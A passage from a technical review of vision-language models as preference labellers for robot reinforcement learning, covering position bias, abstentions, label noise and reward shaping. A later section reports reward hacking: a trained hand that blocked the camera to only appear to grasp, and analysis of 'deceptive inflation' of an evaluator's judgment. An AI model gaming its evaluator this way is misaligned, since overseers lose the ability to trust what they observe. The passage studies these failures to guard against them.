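The change from 0.29 to 0.64 is then equivalent to a rise from 65% to 82%, with no extra frames. These values come from the progress estimates, not the preference head, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. But they show that training alone can make a difference of roughly this size.

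Liang and colleagues also tried GPT-5 mini with many frames, using a method called GVL. The model receives the frames of one attempt in shuffled order and estimates the progress in each. Its $\tau$ was 0.20, equivalent to 60%, only a little above the 55.5% for last frames. This makes it unlikely that giving GPT-5 mini more images would have been enough to close the gap. Eight ordered frames in a direct comparison could still produce a larger gain, because GVL is handicapped by scoring each attempt separately, and shuffling the frames hides the order of events.

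Abstentions may have widened the gap. The prompt let GPT-5 mini abstain by answering -1, while Robometer always has to choose. Liang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the predicted order matches the true one, so an abstention presumably counts as an error. They don't report the abstention rate, but if it was 20% on the pairs that differed in quality, GPT-5 mini would have been right on 69% of the pairs it answered.

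The number of comparisons is also uncertain. With 500 comparisons, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, but five of GPT-5 mini's six results on different tasks, such as 72.7%, are not. All six would fit 150 comparisons, while Robometer's results on the same test fit 500. In the quality test, some results for both models don't fit 500, perhaps because the smaller sets contained fewer distinct pairs. With 150 comparisons, the margin of error for a single set is about 8 points, too small to explain gains of around 30 points.

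The quality labels for these recordings divide attempts into failed, suboptimal and successful. In the example that Liang and colleagues illustrate, the robot in the suboptimal attempt carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it, so the attempt differs from a successful one in its outcome. The path matters in at least one task, where the robot has to move a computer mouse to a given place while avoiding another object. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for that task, or for pairs of attempts that end alike. Robometer's 82.5% is therefore mainly evidence that it can distinguish attempts by how well they turned out.

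### The case for single images

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept one image per side in *VLM-AR3L* because, they say, VLMs reason less reliably about several images or video in visually complex scenes. Their tests include Minecraft, where the camera moves with the player and the background changes constantly. A labeller already has to compare two images, so their concern must be about larger numbers, such as six or sixteen.

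Chen and colleagues don't present a test of this claim. Wu, Zhang and Brandão's test gives it some support, because rows of screenshots worked far worse than paths drawn on one image. Robometer doesn't contradict the claim, because Liang and colleagues trained it to compare sequences. Additional frames may well help a trained model and confuse an untrained one.

Chen and colleagues tested how accurately VLMs compare single images. For each of ten tasks, they collected 100 pairs of images. In 50 pairs, the second image was closer to the goal. In the other 50, it was further away or there was no visible difference. Their best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 70% and 91% in the paper's summary, but that summary mixes results from different prompts. With the short prompt they later used for training, Gemini was right on 58% of the pairs for moving a glass of water and 73% for Soccer, compared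 with 70% and 87% in the summary. With 100 pairs, a result of 58% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The longer prompt asks the VLM to describe both images before comparing them. It helped on those two tasks but lowered accuracy from 82% to 62% on fighting a spider in Minecraft. Averaged over all ten tasks, accuracy was about 79% with either prompt. For OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the longer prompt helped on most tasks, much as the written analysis seemed to help in the original RL-VLM-F experiments.

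Several open-weight models scored exactly 50% on many tasks, but they may not have been guessing. Chen and colleagues counted "no difference" as "the first image is better", so a model that never chose the second image would score 50%. Abstentions were therefore correct on the half of the pairs where the first image was better, which makes these accuracies hard to compare with PLARE's.

The two papers share two tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84% on opening the drawer and 87% on sweeping a cube into a hole with single images, while the Gemini model in PLARE scored 70% and 69% with three frames per segment. The higher scores for single images could be entirely due to other differences between the papers. PLARE used an earlier version of Gemini, its pairs came from random segments that may have differed very little, and a segment is harder to judge than a single moment because it can start and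 end in different states.

### Putting time into the reward instead

The reward in VLM-AR3L still depends on movement, even though each label compares two single images. Chen and colleagues train two reward models on the same labels. One scores a single image, as in RL-VLM-F. The other receives two images and predicts which is closer to the goal. While the agent trains, the second model compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and gives a reward of 1 for progress, -1 for moving away from the goal, and 0 if it isn't confident. The final reward weights the two models' outputs equally.

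They illustrate the benefit with an agent that has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. If A, B and C are places on the ring in clockwise order, a score for single places would have to rank B above A, C above B and A above C to reward clockwise movement, which is impossible. A reward for pairs of images can count "from C to A" as progress, just as it counts "from A to B". The agent learned the task with the reward for pairs and failed with scores for single states.

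VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached a 100% success rate on the six control and robot tasks, but VLM-AR3L did better in Minecraft. It succeeded 95% of the time at milking a cow, compared with 50% for RL-VLM-F, and 85% of the time at fighting a spider, compared with 53%. These results are from the best checkpoint, with only five test attempts in each of three runs, and the errors for RL-VLM-F are large. The same VLM labelled single images for both methods, so the improvement came from the form of the reward.

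This reward captures the direction of change, but the labels still don't reflect the path the agent took. If a gripper brushes against a glass while pulling a drawer, the later image still shows the drawer further open, and the reward is 1. The reward also ignores the size of the change, so an agent might collect more positive rewards than negative ones by opening a drawer slowly and shutting it quickly. Chen and colleagues don't report such behaviour, and mixing in the score for single images would reduce the incentive for it.

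### Choosing a better frame than the last

If a labeller can judge only a few images well, another option is to choose them carefully. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind VLP, do this in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*. Their method, VLMeg, uses a VLM to judge a related question, whether an attempt succeeded rather than which of two attempts was better. They argue against automatically using the last frame because the arm may block the view by then, or the clearest moment may have passed.

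VLMeg first uses a video generator, tuned on a few expert recordings, to produce a video of the task being completed from the robot's actual starting position. It then finds the frame of the real attempt that looks most like the end of that video. The VLM receives this frame, the real first frame and the last generated frame, and decides whether the robot completed the task. If no frame looks similar enough, VLMeg counts the attempt as a failure without querying the VLM.

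In a test on closing a tap, the VLM's accuracy was 100% with the reference images and 42% without them. A second test varied the position of the arm. When the arm was close to where an expert's would be, the VLM labelled every success and failure correctly. When the arm was far from there, the VLM correctly labelled 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It answered "failure" 80% of the time whether or not the attempt had succeeded, so its answer carried no information. The tap was in full view in these images, so an arm in an unexpected place can mislead a VLM even without hiding anything.

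These tests cover one task, but they show a cause of error that more frames wouldn't necessarily remove. VLMeg's choice of frame has the opposite weakness to using the last frame. If a ball rolls into the goal and out again, the program will pick a frame with the ball in the goal, and the VLM will probably count the attempt as a success.

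## Misread images, order effects and refusals to choose

The tap-closing test showed that a VLM can misread an attempt even when the object is in full view. A better VLM or prompt can reduce such errors, but neither can raise the limit that missing evidence sets on label accuracy.

A wrong label doesn't reveal its own cause, but a few simple checks can narrow it down:

| Check | What it can reveal |
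|---|---|
| Show a careful person the same images | Missing evidence, if the person can't tell either |
| Repeat the identical query | Random variation in the VLM's answers |
| Swap the order of the two attempts | *Position bias*: the label follows the order of presentation |
| Ask about each image alone | *Cross-image attribution*: the VLM credits one attempt with a feature of the other |

### Asking twice with the order swapped

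Suppose a VLM sees attempt A first and attempt B second, and answers 0, so it prefers A. If the program then shows B first, the answer should change to 1. If it is 0 again, the VLM has picked the first position both times. An abstention should remain an abstention. The share of $N$ pairs that pass this test is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[J(b_i,a_i) = m(J(a_i,b_i))\big]$$

where $J$ is the VLM's label, and $m$ exchanges 0 and 1 but leaves -1 alone.

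*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) applied this test to image editing. Each judge was given a photograph, an editing instruction and two edited versions, and chose the better edit or called a tie. The table also shows the results of keeping a verdict only when it is the same in both orders. Accuracy is agreement with human preferences, excluding ties.

| Judge | Verdicts that passed the swap test | Pairs decided, one order | Accuracy | Pairs decided, both orders agree | Accuracy |
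|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.9% | 83.6% | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6% | 92.7% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.6% | 97.7% | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 94.3% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 35.2% | 98.1% | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

Repeating a query in the same order reversed 1.0% to 10.5% of verdicts, while swapping the order reversed up to 60.9%. A VLM can therefore give very consistent answers to a repeated query and still have a strong position bias.

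Requiring agreement doubles the number of queries and discards some pairs, but the labels on those pairs were of little use. If a VLM picks the same position in both orders, it is right in one and wrong in the other, so with a random order its label is a coin flip. On the remaining pairs, accuracy rose for four of the judges but fell for Qwen3.5-Plus, which got most of them wrong. The swap test only detects errors that depend on the order, so it misses any misreading that is the same in both.

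A random order also keeps position bias from favouring one kind of attempt. RL-VLM-F draws both images at random, so a VLM's preference for one position adds only noise. If the VLM favoured the second image and a program always showed the newer attempt second, the reward model would learn that newer behaviour is better, whatever the robot did.

Position bias can be much larger for video. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. It chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second, a swing of 17.7 percentage points either side of the 37.9% average. Repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent. The same model had been the most stable judge of edited images, so stability on one kind of material doesn't guarantee stability on another.

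Other measurements vary widely:

- *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) shuffled the images in questions whose answers didn't depend on the order. For most open-source models, predictions differed by close to 30% between the best and worst runs.
- *Order Matters* (2026) found a bias of up to 15% towards the first option when VLMs judged sequences of images.
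- *AesRM* (2026) trained a model to compare the visual quality of videos. Swapping the videos flipped fewer than 20% of its preferences, and around 10% on one benchmark.
- *PlaylistEval* (2026) had models judge written answers about long videos. After a swap, Qwen-3.8-Max chose the same letter 14.8% of the time and Gemini-3.7-Flash 21.6%. Weaker judges were less reliable.

None of these tests compared robot attempts, but they show that position bias was still present in 2026 and that its size depends on the model and the material.

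Huang and colleagues also added marks to the edited images without changing the edits. A small sticker away from the edited area lowered the ratings given by all five judges. A red box around the edited area made their ratings agree less with human ratings. This may matter for trajectory sketches, because a detour puts a longer line on the image. If a VLM marks down cluttered images, it could reject the detour for the wrong reason and still match the ground truth. Drawing meaningless lines of the same length would test this, but Singh and colleagues don't describe such a control.

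### Features credited to the wrong image

*Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model sees yellow tulips in one image and red roses in another. Asked about the first image, the model chooses the caption "yellow tulips and red roses", although it chose correctly when it saw that image alone. In a robot comparison, the VLM might similarly detect a firm grip on the handle in one image and attribute it to the attempt in the other.

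The likely cause is that the model turns both images into one long sequence, and its internal representation of each image can contain information from the other. In a test with 500 image pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually favoured the correct caption when it saw one image. When it saw both, it gave nearly equal probabilities to the correct caption, the other image's caption and a caption merging the two. The problem also appeared in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to varying degrees.

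Swapping the order won't necessarily expose this error, because the model can merge the images the same way both times. Park and colleagues also tried a method designed to reduce position bias, but it didn't consistently help.

The obvious remedy of processing each image separately and combining the answers lowered accuracy when Park and colleagues tested it on MIRB, a benchmark of questions about several images. Accuracy fell from 50.5% to 38.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 41.9% to 35.7% for InternVL3-8B. Separate answers can leave out the difference that the question is about. Their own method keeps all the images in place but covers all except one with noise, repeats this for each image, and combines the model's scores for each possible answer. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to 52.3%. A program that receives only text from a VLM can't use this method because it doesn't have those scores.

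Wu and colleagues found both kinds of error when they tried RL-VLM-F's prompts for SPEAR. The VLM tended to favour the later candidate, whereas the judges in *MEDit-Bench* and *Order Matters* favoured the first, so no single correction would work for every VLM. SPEAR has the VLM analyse each candidate separately before comparing them, and tells it to be conservative when the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that this largely removed both errors and allowed learning on tasks where the original prompts had failed. They don't give reversal rates from a swap test, so the remaining bias is hard to judge.

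Separate descriptions may still work here despite the MIRB result, because how far a drawer is open is a property of each image, while many questions about several images concern the relation between them. But as with RL-VLM-F's written analysis, descriptions that are too vague will lead to abstentions.

### How often VLMs abstain

To measure abstention, Wu and colleagues took pairs of frames from a single demonstration of each task and varied how far apart the frames were. The table gives averages for five open-weight VLMs with the conservative prompt. Accuracy covers only the pairs that the VLMs answered.

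| Frames apart | Abstentions, all tasks | Accuracy, all tasks | Abstentions, drawer opening | Accuracy, drawer opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 61.6% | 79.6% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 49.2% | 91.3% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 29.5% | 100.0% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 11.6% | 99.4% |

Out of 100 pairs of nearly adjacent drawer frames, the VLMs abstained on about 61, got 24 right and got 15 wrong. With frames at least 31 steps apart, they abstained on 12 and got nearly all the others right. This is the same trend that Wang and colleagues found for Gemini-Pro, but here the VLMs were hardly ever wrong once the difference was large. (The averages for all tasks don't cover the same tasks in every row, because shorter demonstrations have no widely spaced frames. The drawer figures avoid this problem.)

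Like Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures, these numbers are for comparing moments and needn't carry over to whole attempts.

Wu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the five VLMs, but abstention can vary a lot between models. On Huang and colleagues' image pairs, the share of ties ranged from 1.9% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 16.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Qwen3.5-Plus was also the least accurate, so a low abstention rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

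### Predicting which pairs the VLM will answer

PEBBLE favours pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. This can backfire with a VLM, because two images that look alike can leave the reward model uncertain and the VLM unable to choose. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer. The network's inputs measure how similar the two images are as a whole and how well their details match, for example whether the gripper is slightly open in one and closed in the other. It learns from the VLM's past answers and abstentions, and keeps learning as the robot's behaviour changes.

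SPEAR scores a pair of candidates $\xi$ by

$$\text{score}(\xi) = D(\xi)\,\Big(\mathbb{H}[y\mid\xi] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{H}[y\mid\xi,\theta]\big]\Big)$$

Here $D(\xi)$ is the predicted probability that the VLM will answer, $y$ is the label, $\theta$ denotes the reward model's parameters, and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The part in large brackets is the expected information from an answer, which is high when different plausible reward models make confident but conflicting predictions. The program then picks a varied set from the high-scoring pairs to avoid querying near-duplicates.

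The predictor is useful but far from perfect. Its mean squared error was about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance of an answer.

Wu and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs for drawer opening. To save time, they replaced the VLM with a simulated labeller that abstained and made mistakes at rates fitted to their earlier measurements:

| How the program chose pairs | Success at the end of training |
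|---|---|
| At random | 14.0% |
| By expected information | 21.0% |
| By predicted chance of an answer | 69.7% |
| By both | 80.7% |

Choosing informative pairs helped little when the labeller often refused to judge them. Choosing only easy pairs worked much better, but combining the two was best, presumably because the reward model learns nothing new from some easy pairs. The results varied considerably between runs, so the gap between the last two methods is less certain than the other gaps.

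With a real VLM, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success on the drawer task, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The VLM abstained on 29.6% of SPEAR's queries and 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's, which left 676 and 729 usable labels. The two methods therefore needed a similar number of usable labels, and SPEAR used fewer queries mostly because the VLM abstained less often. SPEAR took 9.1 hours, including the time spent training the predictor, compared with 13.6 for RL-VLM-F.

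### SPEAR's success rates

SPEAR and RL-VLM-F both used InternVL3-78B, an open-weight VLM, to label single images from six Meta-World tasks. Halfway through training, SPEAR's average success rate was 88.2% and RL-VLM-F's was 65.3%, a gap of 22.9 percentage points. At the end, the rates were 88.9% and 65.1%, a gap of 23.8 points. The abstract gives the final 88.9% with a gap of 23.3 points, which matches neither gap but is close to their average. The paper doesn't explain this figure, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

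Halfway results can be misleading for single tasks, though. The rates given earlier for RL-VLM-F, 11.3% on the drawer task and 88.2% on Soccer, come from that stage. By the end, the drawer rate had risen to 33.9% and the Soccer rate had fallen to 75.4%.

SPEAR also changes how the robot explores, which matters more. At first the robot trains on a reward program that a VLM writes from measurable distances, such as the gap between gripper and handle. When progress on that reward stalls, SPEAR switches to the reward learned from preferences, and sometimes runs a random policy for a while to reach new states. In a test with the simulated labeller, these two additions raised final success from 24.8% to 88.3%. PEBBLE had perfect labels and chose pairs by expected information, yet it averaged only 51.4% on the six tasks and 10.0% on the drawer. Poor exploration can evidently prevent learning even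 when every label is correct, so the overall gap between SPEAR and RL-VLM-F doesn't measure label quality.

SPEAR also learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball on a real robot arm, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. Wu and colleagues report when the policies converged but don't compare SPEAR with another method on the robot.

### What a preference for easy pairs may leave out

Selecting pairs partly by the chance of an answer could cause a problem if the labeller is shown only final-state images. Suppose two attempts end alike but one took a detour. The reward model's prediction for this pair is very uncertain, so the expected information is 0.6, but the predicted chance of an answer is 0.1. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.06. Another pair has visibly different endings, with an expected information of 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of an answer, so it scores 0.09. The program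 will choose the second pair even though an answer about it would be much less informative. Over many rounds, pairs that differ only in the path might almost never reach the labeller.

This is an inference from the scoring rule, not a result from the paper. SPEAR shows one frame per candidate, taken from any point in an attempt, so its labels compare single moments rather than the routes taken. Its selection rule removes pairs of similar moments. The concern applies only if someone uses the same rule to compare whole attempts.

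Even then, skipping a pair that the labeller can't judge loses nothing directly, although it makes the labeller look more accurate, as abstaining did in the earlier invented example. But if the labeller is given the whole motion and the predictor compares only single frames, the predictor will reject pairs that the labeller could have judged, and those labels will be lost.

The simulated labeller couldn't have revealed this problem. Its chance of answering depends on the difference in the simulator's reward between two moments, so it treats moments with equal rewards as hard to tell apart, whatever led to them.

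The real-robot experiments show why the path still matters. During exploration, the arm sometimes pushed too hard on an object's handle. Wu and colleagues dealt with this separately from the VLM's labels, by limiting where the arm could go and adding a small penalty when an obstacle kept it from completing a commanded movement.

One alternative is to use another source of labels for the pairs that a VLM judges badly. *PRIMT* (2025) combines a VLM's labels with those from a language model that reads a text description of each trajectory. The VLM was generally more accurate when the trajectories looked more different. The method gives the language model more weight when the trajectories differ in how the behaviour develops over time.

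In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) instead try to produce attempts that are easier to tell apart. They train several policies from scratch for a legged robot and compare attempts from different policies. A predictor learns which pairs a labeller can judge, and the robot gets part of its reward for behaviour that is easy to distinguish from that of earlier policies. Since the labeller compares motion, two attempts can be easy to tell apart because their paths differ. The drawback is that the reward no longer reflects only what the labeller prefers.

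### Ranking several images at once

A program can also get more from each query by asking the VLM to rank several images. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests this with three, four or five images at a time. The reward model learns from the ranking through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options:

$$P(\sigma^{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ \sigma^{(K)}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{R_j}}$$

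Here $R_k$ is the reward model's score for the image in place $k$. The formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the remaining images. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the top image first is 0.67, and the probability of then choosing the middle one is 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. For two images, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

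The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller and gave each method four groups of images in each of 182 rounds:

| Method | VLM calls | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 3 images | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranking 4 images | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking 5 images | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Pairs, one prompt | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F's two prompts | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
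| Perfect labels for pairs | None | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings had no clear advantage. Each result averages only five runs, with standard errors that often exceed 10 points. Training with Bradley-Terry on all the pairs from each ranking gave similar results, and no difference from Plackett-Luce remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On closing the door and pressing the button, every method that used the VLM did far worse than training on perfect labels, so the form of the labels was probably not the main problem.

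Ranking three images once per round reduced the number of calls to 182, but success on the drawer task fell to 49%, and one of the five runs failed completely.

The ranking prompt also doesn't let the VLM abstain, even if the differences between images are slight. It must rank closed drawers that look identical, and each arbitrary choice becomes a label. A ranking of five images implies ten comparisons, but one misread image can make four of them wrong. Checking for position bias is also harder, because five images can be shown in 120 orders, while a pair can be shown in only two. The paper doesn't report a test of order effects.

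Choosing more varied images seemed to matter more than ranking them. With one ranking of three images per round, success on the drawer task was 27% when the program picked images at random and 93% when it picked them from different stages of the task. That comparison used only three runs, but it fits SPEAR's finding that a VLM is most useful when the images it compares are clearly different.

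## What wrong labels do to the learned behaviour

Even with well-chosen images, a VLM gets some labels wrong. The harm depends on how many errors there are and on whether they cancel out over many labels or keep pushing the reward in the same direction.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a labeller prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability $P$, and each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the attempts look like. A label for A is either a preference for A that didn't flip or a preference for B that did. The share of labels for A is therefore

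$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below 0.5, the factor $1-2e$ is positive and the majority of labels still favours the same attempt. With $P=0.9$ and $e=0.2$, 74% of the labels favour A. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two totals, about 1.05 instead of 2.2, but still scores A higher. However, identifying the majority with the same confidence takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many for a flip rate of 20% and 25 times for 40%.

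If the flip rate is known, the reward model can be trained to allow for it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which gives a flip rate of $e=0.05$ because half of the random answers are right by luck. A VLM that picks the second position in 40% of queries, regardless of the images, has a flip rate of 20% if the program shuffles the order, because half of those picks are wrong.

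The result is different when the errors depend on something the images don't show. Suppose a VLM sees only the last frames and picks the attempt with the wider-open drawer 90% of the time. In 80% of pairs, that attempt was better. In the other 20%, the arm hit a cup during that attempt, and anyone who had watched would have preferred the other one. The VLM is then right about 90% of the pairs without a collision and 10% of the pairs with one, so its overall accuracy is again 74%.

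The table shows how often the majority verdict on a pair is correct in these two invented cases:

| Labels per pair | Random flips | Hidden collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 89% | 79% |
| 25 | Over 99% | 80% |

More labels eventually correct nearly all the random errors. With hidden collisions, more labels only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs. Label accuracy is 74% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

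The calculation assumes independent errors, but a VLM usually gives the same answer when asked about the same images again. In practice, the program labels many different pairs, and the reward model averages the labels across pairs that contain similar states.

### Errors on images that look alike

A VLM makes more labelling mistakes when the two images are similar. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares such mistakes with randomly flipped labels at the same error rate. On CartPole, the smallest of three Qwen2.5-VL models got 45.8% of its labels wrong, yet the agent learned from them and reached a return of -201, where values nearer zero are better. With random flips at the same rate, the agent failed completely, with a return of -2,237.

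Li and colleagues explain this by noting that most of the errors involved nearly identical images. If two poles lean by almost the same angle, ranking them wrongly hardly changes what the agent should do. The reward model can still learn that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

This didn't make the VLM's errors harmless in general. On CartPole, the two larger models had error rates of 7.0% and 0.8%, and both led to lower returns than random flips at those rates, though Li and colleagues ran each only once. On Meta-World's Soccer task, where the goal sometimes almost hid the ball from the camera, the three models got between 30% and 46% of labels wrong and none of the policies solved the task. The damage depends on which pairs the VLM gets wrong and how much the task depends on those pairs.

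### How a label on the last frame spreads

When a label compares two whole attempts, the Bradley-Terry formula uses each attempt's total reward, summed over all its steps. Suppose the reward model gives equal totals to two attempts at opening a drawer. The second attempt leaves the drawer one centimetre further open, but the arm hits a cup on the way. A VLM compares the last frames and prefers the second attempt.

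The slope of the loss with respect to each step's reward in the second attempt is $P-y$, or $0.5-1=-0.5$. The slope is the same for every step because each reward enters the sum in the same way, so the loss does not identify the last frame as the reason for the label. Training therefore raises the reward for the whole attempt, including the moment when the arm hits the cup, and lowers the reward for the cleaner attempt.

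Other labels can undo this. If collisions are equally common in winning and losing attempts, the pushes on the collision states roughly cancel. But fast, rough attempts might open the drawer further within the time limit, so collision states would appear more often in winning attempts.

Suppose attempts with a collision win 60% of comparisons against attempts without one, and the reward model attributes this entirely to the collisions. The total reward for an attempt with a collision must then be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If each collision lasts 5 steps, that is about 0.08 per step. A policy could then collect about 4 extra points by pressing against the cup for 50 steps, even though no labeller preferred such behaviour.

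A reward model trained on enough varied attempts may instead learn to predict the labels from the drawer's position. Collision states then get neither extra reward nor a penalty, so the reward does not discourage the policy from hitting the cup if the quickest route runs through it. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have measured how often VLM labels based on final frames lead to either result.

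A label on two single states changes only the scores of those states and any others the reward model treats as similar. If the VLM prefers an image of an open drawer, for example, a collision 40 steps earlier gets no credit. But if the VLM misreads an image, the robot can receive the wrong reward at every step it spends in the state shown.

### When the policy finds the errors

Training changes the policy to collect more reward, so it can steer the robot toward states that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point instead of 0 to one state in a hundred and scores the others correctly. The average error on a random sample of states is 0.01. But if the policy learns to hold the arm in an overrated state for 100 steps, it collects 100 undeserved points.

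Underrating a good state often does less harm than overrating a bad one, because the robot may still reach the goal by another route. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a test of this difference with simulated errors in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Rewarding the agent for instructions it hadn't carried out slowed learning more than giving no instruction rewards at all.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives a more direct example. A VLM watched a robot and gave a reward of 0 or 1. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the VLM often reported success too early. Both studies used direct rewards, without a reward model trained on preferences to reduce the effect of occasional mistakes.

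In the best-known case with preference labels, the labellers were people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Lang and colleagues describe the robot as a simulated hand.

The policy could learn this behaviour without any idea of deception. The manipulator probably passed in front of the object during early practice, and the labellers preferred those clips because they looked like progress. Training then made the movement more common. Every labeller who watched from that camera was likely to make the same mistake, so adding more labellers would not have helped.

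The labellers watched video clips, so they could see the manipulator move, but they couldn't see how far it was from the object along the line of sight. More frames wouldn't have helped. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at a different angle would probably also have worked, but a trajectory sketch drawn from the original viewpoint would not have, because it loses depth in the same way.

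### Why more comparisons don't remove the incentive

Lang and colleagues also worked out which reward standard training learns from a labeller with a limited view. Let $G(\vec{s})$ be the true total reward of trajectory $\vec{s}$, $O(\vec{s})$ what the labeller observes, and $B$ the labeller's belief about which trajectories could lie behind that observation. If a trajectory always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons teach the reward model the total

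$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(\vec{s}))}\big[G(\vec{s}\,')\big]$$

up to a constant. This is what the labeller would expect the attempt to be worth, given what was visible. A policy that maximizes it produces the attempts that look best.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the learned policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$, then the learned policy must have at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that it makes the labeller overestimate its attempts more than the optimal policy would, as in the false grasp. *Overjustification* means that it gives up real performance to keep the labeller from underestimating it. For example, an arm might spend time moving out of the camera's way after every small pull on a drawer, so that the progress is always visible.

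One possible remedy is to include the labeller's limited view in the training formula. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of their software-installing assistant in which standard training had led to the wrong action. The change led to the right action in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Using this remedy with a VLM that is shown only last frames would require knowing what the VLM assumes about the missing motion, which is much harder to specify for a robot arm than for a short list of possible installations.

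### Using the labels for guidance instead of reward

VLM-PBRS, Müller and Kudenko's potential-based method, also limits the damage from wrong labels. It adds only the change in potential, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, to a trustworthy reward for reaching the goal, which guarantees that wrong labels can't change which policy is best.

This stops a policy from benefiting from a state that only looks good. For example, suppose the potential is 0.8 when the gripper merely appears to hold an object and 0.2 in neighbouring states, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Moving into the overrated state gives a reward of 0.592, each further step there gives $-0.008$, and moving back out gives $-0.602$. If the score itself were the reward, the robot would receive 0.8 for every step it stayed.

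Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below 0.9, less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that the step into the goal always brings a positive reward.

Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of wrong labels on a door-opening task in Meta-World by replacing the VLM with a script that computed the correct label from the positions of the gripper and the door, then flipped it at a fixed rate. They ran the experiment 20 times for each accuracy level. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with a gain in efficiency from 60% accuracy upwards. Below 50%, the agent tended to start out worse than one with no shaping, but it still learned the task, even when every label was wrong. They suspect that even misleading guidance made the robot explore more.

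Reversing every label is a systematic error, but a different one from reversing only the labels on attempts with hidden collisions. The guarantee covers both because it holds for any potential. But it doesn't limit how long learning takes, and misleading guidance could keep a robot from finding the goal in a limited number of steps.

With real VLM labels, VLM-PBRS learned the button-press and window-opening tasks faster than training on the goal reward alone, even though many of the labels were wrong. On the button-press task it also beat a hand-written reward. The labels came from Ovis2, an open-weight VLM with 16 billion parameters, which was right on 59.4% of the button-press pairs it answered and 54.7% of the window-opening pairs. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. In all four Meta-World tasks, Ovis2 chose the second image in at least 80% of its labels.

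Ovis2's labels were no better than chance on opening a drawer and opening a door. On these tasks, VLM-PBRS did slightly better than the goal reward alone, while RL-VLM-F, with the same goal reward added to its learned reward, did worse. Müller and Kudenko also tried a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels, but it made no clear difference on the four tasks.

This protection depends on a correct test for success. The simulator supplied one in the experiments, but a real robot would need a sensor or some other success detector. If a VLM were the detector, its false reports of success would become part of the goal reward, and the guarantee would protect the wrong goal. The method also doesn't make up for the motion missing from a final image, because even correct labels about the path can't change the best policy.

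### Discarding ties and using dropout

The PLARE experiments, in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, tested two simpler defences. The first was to leave out pairs that Gemini had called equal:

| Task | Success with ties included | Success with ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Sweep Into | 62.0% | 65.5% |
| Plate Slide | 51.1% | 56.3% |
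| Door Open | 69.5% | 70.9% |

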